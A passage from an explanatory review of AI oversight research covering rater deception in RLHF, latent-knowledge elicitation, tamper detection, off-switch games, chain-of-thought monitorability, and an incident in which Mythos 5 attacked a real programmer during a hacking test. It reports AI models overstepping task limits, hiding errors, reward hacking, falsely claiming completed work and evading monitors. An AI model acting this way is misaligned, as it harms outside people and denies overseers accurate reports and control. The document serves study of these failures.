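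while a visible error looks worth −5. Hiding the error therefore adds 12 to the apparent value of a failed installation, and the software still does not work.

If half of all installations fail, the rater values an agent that shows its errors at (7 − 5)/2 = 1 on average and an agent that hides them at 7, although both are really worth 2.5. Training therefore favours the agent that hides its errors. The rater's 0.8 probability of success after a silent log is then too high, because only half of that agent's silent logs come from successful installations.

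Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general model of this problem. Write s for everything that happened in a run, o for the record the rater sees, and G(s) for the run's true value. The rater's belief state assigns a probability B(s′|o) to each run s′ that might have produced the record. To the rater, the run looks worth

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o) G(s′).

The rater compares two records at a time and prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much better the first looks and β is how consistently the rater picks the better-looking one. With enough comparisons, training can work out every Δ, and therefore G_obs up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. If the rater sees everything, G_obs equals G. Otherwise, training maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the true average J. Lang and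 colleagues prove this for records without random noise.

The two averages would agree if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves. For example, a rater who knew that the agent hides every error would value a silent log at 2.5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at the log.

### Raters who are too trusting or too suspicious

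In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. A successful CUDA installation always appears in the log. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either did not try to install it or failed and hid the error. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the agent's reward and installing CUDA adds 10. A failure subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts a further r because the rater dislikes the hiding.

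The paper's experiment sets r = 1. A rater who thinks a hidden failure has probability p then values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at 1 − 6p, and a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the failure therefore earns the higher rating whenever p is below 5/6, even if the rater is 80 per cent sure that a failure was hidden.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater. A program learned rewards from the rater's choices, then calculated the best behaviour under those rewards:

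| Chance that CUDA installs | Rater's suspicion | Truly best behaviour | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Try, and show any error (worth 3.5) | Try, and hide any error (worth 3) |
| 10% | 90% | Do not try (worth 1) | Try, and show any error (worth −2.5) |

The less suspicious rater scores the agent higher for hiding errors (4.5) than for showing them (3.5). In the case with the more suspicious rater, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But this rater gives a log without CUDA −4.4 and an open attempt −2.5. The agent learns to make a nearly hopeless attempt because the error message rules out a hidden failure. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace one bad incentive with another.

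### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's overestimates and underestimates separately. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a run, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate, counting overestimates as zero. Compared with an alternative behaviour, an agent's behaviour shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the rater and has a larger E⁺. It shows *overjustification* if it is actually worse and has a smaller E⁻. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

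Hiding errors from the less suspicious rater is deceptive inflation because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. The hopeless attempt is overjustification because it lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 but also lowers the true value by 3.5.

The paper's central theorem compares behaviour that is best by J_obs but not by J with behaviour that is best by J but not by J_obs. The best-looking behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions, because

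J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The best-looking behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best behaviour, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Since J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻, it must also have a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻. A larger E⁺ combined with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a smaller E⁻ combined with a lower J is overjustification. The theorem assumes that training finds the best-looking behaviour, which real training may not do.

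A second example uses a package that produces no message when it installs successfully. When the rater thought silence was 90 per cent likely to mean success, the agent learned to skip the installation. When the rater thought it was only 10 per cent likely, the agent learned to switch on a detailed log that the rater did not want to read.

### What a model of the rater's beliefs can recover

If developers know what the rater believes on seeing each record, training can look for a true value G that would explain the rater's choices. This determines G up to a constant in the second example but not in the CUDA example, because there a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the rater thinks both cases equally likely, the comparisons reveal only that their average value is 10. Both could be worth 10, or success could be worth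 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. If training selects 0 and 20, it will teach the agent to switch error messages off. More comparisons would not help, because they would reveal only the same average.

Lang and colleagues tried this kind of training in four simulated cases. It found the truly best behaviour in three, while ordinary training found it in none. It failed in one of the two CUDA cases. Both had the ambiguity just described, and the researchers attribute the success in the other to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in G.

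Finding out what raters believe is harder, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) simplifies the problem by modelling a conversation as a set of yes-or-no facts and the listener's beliefs about them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that someone has to specify these beliefs by hand, an approach that does not extend to open-ended tasks.

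### Experiments with people and language models

The simulations show what perfect training would do with an idealised rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. These raters could see the model's whole answer but had only three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgments.

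For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of human feedback. For the programs, they first watched raters work and found that the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. Passing these tests matched the raters' judgments better than true correctness did.

Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. For the passages, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one kind of feedback and from 47 to 70 per cent with the other. For the programs, that share rose by 18 points. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests and were harder to read. These models had only 7 billion parameters and are now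 old, but nobody had told them to mislead the raters.

Li and colleagues studied agents that use tools. In one task, an agent answered questions by searching the web, but it could also consult a forbidden source that held the correct answers. Training rewarded the final answer regardless of how the agent found it. Three small models used the forbidden source in less than 1 per cent of cases before training and in at least 99.7 per cent afterwards. They passed off its answers as ordinary search results in only 5 to 15 per cent of cases, so they mostly broke the rule without actively concealing it.

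Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in every task, but their figures show this only for the search task. In a role-playing task and a shopping task, measured misbehaviour fell in five of six comparisons, although the shopping agents still used a restricted tool about once per run.

Adding a fixed monitor that penalised suspected deception did not reliably help. In the search task, two of the three models still used the forbidden source almost every time, and the third did so in 37 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues explain that once a deceptive answer gets past a fixed monitor, training reinforces it until it dominates. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can cause a related problem.

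Their remedy is to train the monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the complete record of a run and has to name the deceptive behaviour, quote the evidence and explain how the two are connected. A separate program checks that the quotes are real, and a fixed language model judges whether they support the accusation. Each accusation that passes both checks lowers the agent's reward. In the search task, use of the forbidden source fell to zero, and the agents answered 38 to 47 per cent of questions correctly without it, compared with 16 to 33 per cent before any training. A smaller model also worked as the monitor for the largest agent.

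When the quotes were not checked, the language model accepted about half of the invalid accusations, and the agents went back to using the forbidden source almost every time. Li and colleagues prove that the method makes honest behaviour optimal if the judge's errors are small enough and the penalty outweighs the gain from deception. But this result relies on the deception appearing somewhere in the record. The monitor succeeds largely because it can read steps that the original reward did not take into account, so its advantage comes more from extra information than from better use of the same information.

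### Asking the model what it knows

When no record shows what happened, the rater could ask the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to answer such questions honestly. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A model that predicts the camera's images may have to represent the theft internally, even though the images still show a diamond. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that the danger grows if a planning program searches for actions whose predicted images look good, because some of those actions tamper with the camera.

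The obvious approach is to ask the model whether the diamond is there and reward correct answers in cases where people know the truth. A model trained this way might learn to answer from its own information about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both strategies give the same answers and earn the same rewards whenever the camera is right. People need the model's answer when someone has fooled the camera, and those are the only cases where the two strategies differ.

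Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this argument precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model will learn to give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. A model may also learn to do this if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would be wrong in some other situation.

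The second result proves only that there is a risk. It applies to training that does not favor any particular model among those that behave equally well on the training cases. A method that also examined a model's internal calculations might favor some of these models over others, so the theorem does not rule out such a method. Friedl and colleagues do not offer a solution, and they assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the further difficulty that the variables may differ.

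Researchers have tried several approaches since 2021. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, discusses further proposals in a follow-up post and gives one or two counterexamples to each. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal values, could usually recover the right answer anyway.

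A method that detects planted errors may not detect errors that arise in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had detected a planted fault almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that their own training had produced.

### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the vault into a test for detection methods. The vault is a list in a short computer program, and other lines of the program are written to steal or protect the diamond. Three measurements check the highest hardness among the vault's items, the highest shine among them, and the vault's printed description. A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and change the other two measurements so that they still indicate a diamond.

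The detector learns from two sets of examples. In the trusted set, the measurements are always right. The untrusted set includes cases in which all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond, but these cases are not labeled. Because the measurements agree, like false meter readings that fit each other, comparing them cannot expose the theft, so the detector has to use what a language model has learned about the program itself.

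One method trains a probe on examples of failed tampering. If two measurements report a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. From such cases, the probe may learn to recognise signs of tampering that are also present when all three measurements agree.

On the vault programs, four methods clearly beat simple ones, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. On invented stories about an AI system that deceives auditors, the best method fell well short of such a detector. In the most realistic test, which was to distinguish correct computer code from code that merely passed its tests, no method did much better than the simple ones. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves, so the results may not apply to tampering that a model discovers in training.

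### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

Training on ratings rewards an AI for looking successful. In an *assistance game*, the AI assistant instead receives the same payoff as the person it helps, though at first only the person knows what that payoff depends on. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study what the best assistant would do when neither the assistant nor the person sees everything, in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

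Suppose an installation works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, the person's best choice is not to run it, which gives 0. If the assistant turns on logging, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. Hiding errors would lower the assistant's own payoff, so the best assistant reveals them. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to hide anything if it knows nothing that the person doesn't.

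If the assistant knows more than the person, hiding information can be the best thing to do. Suppose a person picks a version of CUDA from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions work with the other software. If the assistant cannot send a message, it should remove the versions that do not work. A person who knows this rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. The assistant would not need to hide anything if it could explain everything without any drawbacks, but real explanations take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

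Emmons and colleagues give two other reasons. An assistant might misrepresent the available options to learn which kind a person prefers. It might also simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. For example, one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A person who reads a short summary learns only which setting is better, so they compare an expected value of 4 with 0. A person who reads the full manual also learns the exact value. In their model, people make more mistakes when the difference is small, so the person gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

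These results make it harder for an overseer to set rules about withholding information. A ban would rule out the useful shortened list, but a person who sees only that list cannot tell whether the assistant removed the versions that don't work or the ones that do.

### Acting without asking

A similar problem arises when a person can switch the assistant off. Earlier theory showed that an assistant with the same goals as a rational, fully informed person has no reason to avoid being switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the assistant can have such a reason when it and the person each know something the other does not.

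In their example, an assistant has a program for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
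| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best choice is to allow the program only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and asks first only for modern ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without giving the person a chance to stop it, even though both want the same outcome.

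Giving the person more information does not always solve this. Garber and colleagues prove that the best achievable payoff never falls when either side learns more, but the best assistant may then wait for permission less often. Adding a limited communication channel can also make it wait less often. Their model assumes that asking carries no penalty and the person makes no mistakes, so impatience and poor judgment do not explain these results.

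If the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, it can always wait for permission without lowering the payoff. In the example, it only has to say which type of program it has. The person then allows the two good combinations and stops the two bad ones, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The person can rely on this message because both sides are assumed to share the same payoff. Otherwise, the person would have to check the assistant's report.

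## AI models' accounts of their own reasoning and actions

No instrument measures an AI model's reasons for doing something, so researchers test the accuracy of models' own reports by setting up cases in which they know part of the truth in advance. For example, they give a model a programming task that it can pass only by cheating, then check whether its chain of thought mentions the cheating.

### Visibility, faithfulness and monitorability

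*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people often treat as one. Reasoning is *visible* if an observer can read it. It is *faithful* if it reflects the internal computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is *monitorable* if a particular monitor can detect it from the reasoning or the answer more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict.

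How much of a model's reasoning outsiders can see depends on what the developer discloses. Some developers release only a summary, which may leave out the hesitations and changes of mind that would have shown how sure the model was. Monitorability depends partly on the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor can't read French.

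In their first case study, Li, Ma and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. To test whether the model's written reasoning was connected to its computation, they neutralised a component of its internal values associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised a random component. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence of a connection is modest.

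Three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human one in 42 per cent of cases, whereas rating every analysis correct would have matched it in 53 per cent. Across analyses from the DeepSeek model and two larger models, the majority verdict was "incorrect" for only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. In one of the other 30, the DeepSeek model wrote that a certain character hidden in a string would make the program write past the end of its memory. The majority accepted this, but every function involved stops at that character, so nothing overflows.

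Two people who saw the same material agreed moderately well, so the material contained usable evidence. This jury was weak at judging what it read, so more faithful reasoning would not have helped it. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models will probably make better jurors.

### Hint tests

In a *hint test*, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a planted cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model answers B without the cue and D with it, the cue probably changed the answer. If the chain of thought then argues for D without mentioning the professor, it leaves out a probable cause of the answer.

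The best-known figures come from a 2025 Anthropic study. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. The study covered only two models, both now old.

Young tested 12 open-weight models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In these cases, the rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

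A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These rates depend heavily on the test. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The kind of hint matters even more. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but under 2 per cent of helpful ones. No single percentage can therefore describe a model's faithfulness in the way that an error margin describes a speedometer's accuracy.

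Even when the reasoning mentions a hint, it may not describe the hint's effect correctly. In their second case study, Li, Ma and colleagues found 48 questions that the DeepSeek model answered correctly until the prompt attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In a selected set of such cases, 73 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert. A monitor that also had the correct answers identified without error whether the model had followed the expert in each of 22 cases.

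That monitor did not need the reasoning, because comparing the final answer with the correct one gives the same result. The researchers also tried seven times to find a specific place inside the model where the expert's opinion took effect, and failed. The behaviour was easy to monitor, but nobody knows whether the reasoning described it faithfully.

### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

A monitor does not need a full account of how a model reached its answer if it can tell whether the model is about to cause harm. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability directly. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a suite of 13 evaluations, in 24 environments, which establish the truth in three ways:

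| Type | How researchers know the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing in the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes | A model diagnoses a patient with and without seeing the patient's own guess |
| Process | A correct answer requires one of a few known methods | A physics problem that needs a particular theorem |
| Outcome | The result itself shows what happened | A programming task is impossible, so passing its tests requires cheating |

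The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that always or never raises the alarm scores zero, one that tosses a coin scores 0.25, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.98. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading for a rare behaviour, because a monitor that never raises the alarm would nearly always be right.

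Scoring for intervention tests needs an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model picks option D in 25 per cent of runs without a hint and in 85 per cent with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71 per cent of the D answers. A monitor therefore receives the full detection score if it flags at least 71 per cent of the D answers given with the hint, although the hint may have caused a larger share.

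The evaluations showed that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can sometimes use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power to run. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

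OpenAI also tracked two of its models through *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards successful results. Average monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked dip midway through one model's training. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from only two training runs, on models from 2025.

Monitors did worst on a set of tasks that the model could not complete because its tools failed or essential information was missing. Some models claimed to have finished, and their reasoning contained no sign that they were lying. Such a lie takes no planning, so the model does not need to write anything about it in its reasoning.

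The researchers used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's models in the comparison. In April 2026, they released most of the datasets and the scoring code (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so others can now repeat the tests with different monitors.

### How training changes the sensor

A model's reasoning can change if training rewards or penalises what a monitor finds there. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives an example from a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

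During the run, words associated with *reward hacking* (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. A monitor that counted such words would have indicated that the model was cheating much less. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

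Suppose one run in ten contains a hack and the model's reasoning never reports a hack that did not happen. At the start of training, a run whose reasoning mentions no hack has a 1.2 per cent chance of containing one. By the end, the chance is 3.9 per cent. Anyone still using the error rate measured at the start would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three, even if the model hacked no more often than before.

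Developers have also rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning by mistake. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the reasoning text in 8 per cent of training episodes. OpenAI also graded reasoning by accident, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 per cent of the concern the mistake would otherwise have added.

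Reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody penalises it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a study of two abilities that could weaken monitoring. One is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, which lets a model leave out a revealing step. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first ability improved with lower *perplexity* in the underlying model, meaning it predicted text better, and with some changes to the model's architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve the second.

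Neither ability shows that a model will hide anything, and OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies for monitorability. The study found that reinforcement learning may increase models' control over their reasoning, while earlier evaluations found no lasting fall in monitorability during such training. These findings are compatible because the earlier evaluations measured what monitors could detect, whereas the study measured what models could do if they tried.

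The trend is still worrying, because developers want lower perplexity for other reasons. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. If so, ordinary progress in AI weakens this form of monitoring. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September it had released Astra, which is substantially better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 at both abilities, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes.

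The weakening can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should regularly publish a small set of indicators so that outsiders can track the change. Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers for such reports.

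### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. It asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real programmer's public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the programmer. It called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

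*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model submitted malicious code because it lacked information. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary and continue from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

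With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting any run in which it prepared or attempted a harmful step. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

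The same gap appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which did not attack, though it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. The result also depends on the question, since only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the programmer was real.

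A direct answer can therefore be true and still fail to predict what the model will do. A monitor could instead ask the model whether each risky action would harm someone, and block the action if the answer is yes. But Mythos 5 usually answered this question incorrectly without enough of the clarifications, and nobody had supplied them in the original incident.

The chain of thought was not a reliable warning either. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When a model did consider harm, it often then stated that the target was simulated.

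The researchers also found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the reasons models gave when asked whether the programmer was real. One was that the project's owner must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the programmer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

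All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the programmer was simulated and that carrying on was therefore acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model tested. Because the errors all favor the same conclusion, they resemble a constant bias in a sensor rather than random noise, and reading more of the text would not average them out.

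A model's mistaken account of its situation misleads a monitor that accepts it. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one incident, because the model's reasoning justified what it did. In its analysis of other incidents, Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

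The researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models did so in at most 1 per cent. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that its tools were returning invented results.

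The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, but their evidence is indirect. Their experiments cover only hacking exercises and depend heavily on what the models wrote. Nobody knows how to verify that text, but the researchers say they could not have understood the incident at all without it.

### How far to rely on written reasoning

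The usual argument for monitoring the chain of thought is that it is useful, though imperfect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends investing in it alongside existing safety methods. Without it, overseers would often see only the model's actions, and monitors that see only actions do considerably worse.

Defenders also argue that a model has little choice but to write out its reasoning when a task is hard. A person can add 7 and 5 silently but needs paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and the paper then shows the working. Similarly, if a model can carry out a complicated harmful plan only by writing out the steps, a monitor can read them. On this view, hint tests exaggerate the danger because a model needs little reasoning to follow a hint. The false claims to have finished an impossible task were hard to detect because they also took little reasoning.

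*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that this argument has exceptions. Even on tasks that the models could not do without written reasoning, the text sometimes did not reveal what had influenced the result. The paper does not settle why. A model may have to write down the steps of a calculation but not what led it to choose them. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so they do not show how often a large model could hide a dangerous plan in this way.

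The argument also weakens as models improve, because they need written steps for fewer tasks. And it does not cover the problem with Mythos 5, whose reasoning often described the attack in detail but misdescribed the victim. A monitor could have caught this by checking the claim about the victim against other evidence instead of looking only for bad intentions.

A monitor should therefore give more weight to reasoning that contains a plan to cheat than to reasoning that looks innocent. A plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, since a model has little reason to invent one. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong, and its strength depends on how often the monitor misses cheating, which varies with the model, the task and the training.

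### Training models to report accurately

Most models have had little training in describing their own behaviour, and they seldom report their mistakes unprompted. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to a monitor. When the tool was optional, they used it in about 16 per cent of the cases that called for it. Given a choice of monitors, they systematically picked the least strict.

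One remedy is to train the chain of thought to be more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. The reward is high when the output is hard to predict from the prompt alone but easy to predict with the reasoning as well. The method does not use a monitor during training, so the model gets no practice in satisfying one.

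In tests, the method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, one of them because of training against a monitor. In models without such damage, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* notes that informative reasoning may still be hard to read, and that a monitor can misjudge even clear reasoning, as the jury did with the security analyses.

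Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an *observer* to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The observer's only job is to accurately describe the assistant that talks to the user. It uses the same parameters as the assistant, but it has a separate role in the conversation and refers to the assistant in the third person.

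Much of the training uses questions with answers that researchers can check. For example, the observer predicts what the assistant will do when given a user's message, and the researchers find the right answer by running the assistant on that message several times. In a later stage, the observer predicts how a specific change to the prompt would alter the assistant's behaviour, and earns more reward the closer its stated probability is to the real frequency.

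The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that were not in its training, including flattery, lying under pressure and reward hacking. The score is the probability that a method rates a random case of the behaviour as more suspicious than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| The same kind of training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
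| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A program that translates the model's internal values into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer correctly reported that the claim was false. Two larger models scored only 0.684 and 0.647 after training on the same data, which suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's parameters. The observer may be using information that never appears in the transcript.

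The observer lost its advantage when the methods included reasoning before answering, scoring 0.823, about the same as an outside model. The tests also left out the assistant's chain of thought, which made the task harder for outside monitors than it often is in practice. The reward-hacking test had only 40 cases.

This training avoids part of the problem that Friedl and colleagues identified, in which a model learns to give the answer its evaluator expects. The correct answer depends largely on what the assistant did when the researchers ran it, rather than on what a person believes about it. But researchers can check the observer's answers only about behaviour they can produce and recognise. If they ask whether the assistant would misbehave in a situation they cannot recreate, they have no correct answer to compare with the observer's reply.

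## What estimation theory can and cannot offer AI oversight

The safety guarantees for cars and robots rest on several ingredients, from a model of the machine to a safe fallback. AI oversight has a counterpart to each of them, but some of the counterparts are weak:

| Ingredient | In a car or robot | In AI oversight | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the system | Equations of motion | A description of what the agent may do next | For the software around the agent and for small task environments, but not for the agent itself |
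| Error bound | "At most 2 metres a second too low" | A limit on how badly the monitor can misjudge the agent | No, only detection rates measured in tests |
| Independent sensors | Radar, wheel sensor, camera | Action logs, chain of thought, the model's internal values | Partly, because several of these come from the agent itself |
| Consistency test | Residual between predicted and actual readings | Comparing the agent's report with the log | Yes for recorded actions, no for purposes |
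| Margin | Stopping two metres early | A lower alarm threshold or fewer permissions | Yes, but nobody can calculate how large it must be |
| Safe fallback | Braking to a halt | Stopping the agent or handing over to a person | Often |

The missing error bound matters most because the margin depends on it. Suppose a monitor scores each action from 0 to 1 for suspicion. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 to add a margin would still not stop a harmful action that the monitor mistakenly scores at 0.01. UK AISI describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

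Extra monitors help less when they can fail for the same reason. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that failure rates multiply when components fail independently. Two monitors that each miss one attack in 100 would then both miss only one in 10,000. But if they are built on similar models, and one attack in 200 fools both for the same reason, at least one in 200 gets through. The rule that a system must stay observable without any 2s of its sensors has the same weakness, because it assumes that at most s sensors give false readings at once.

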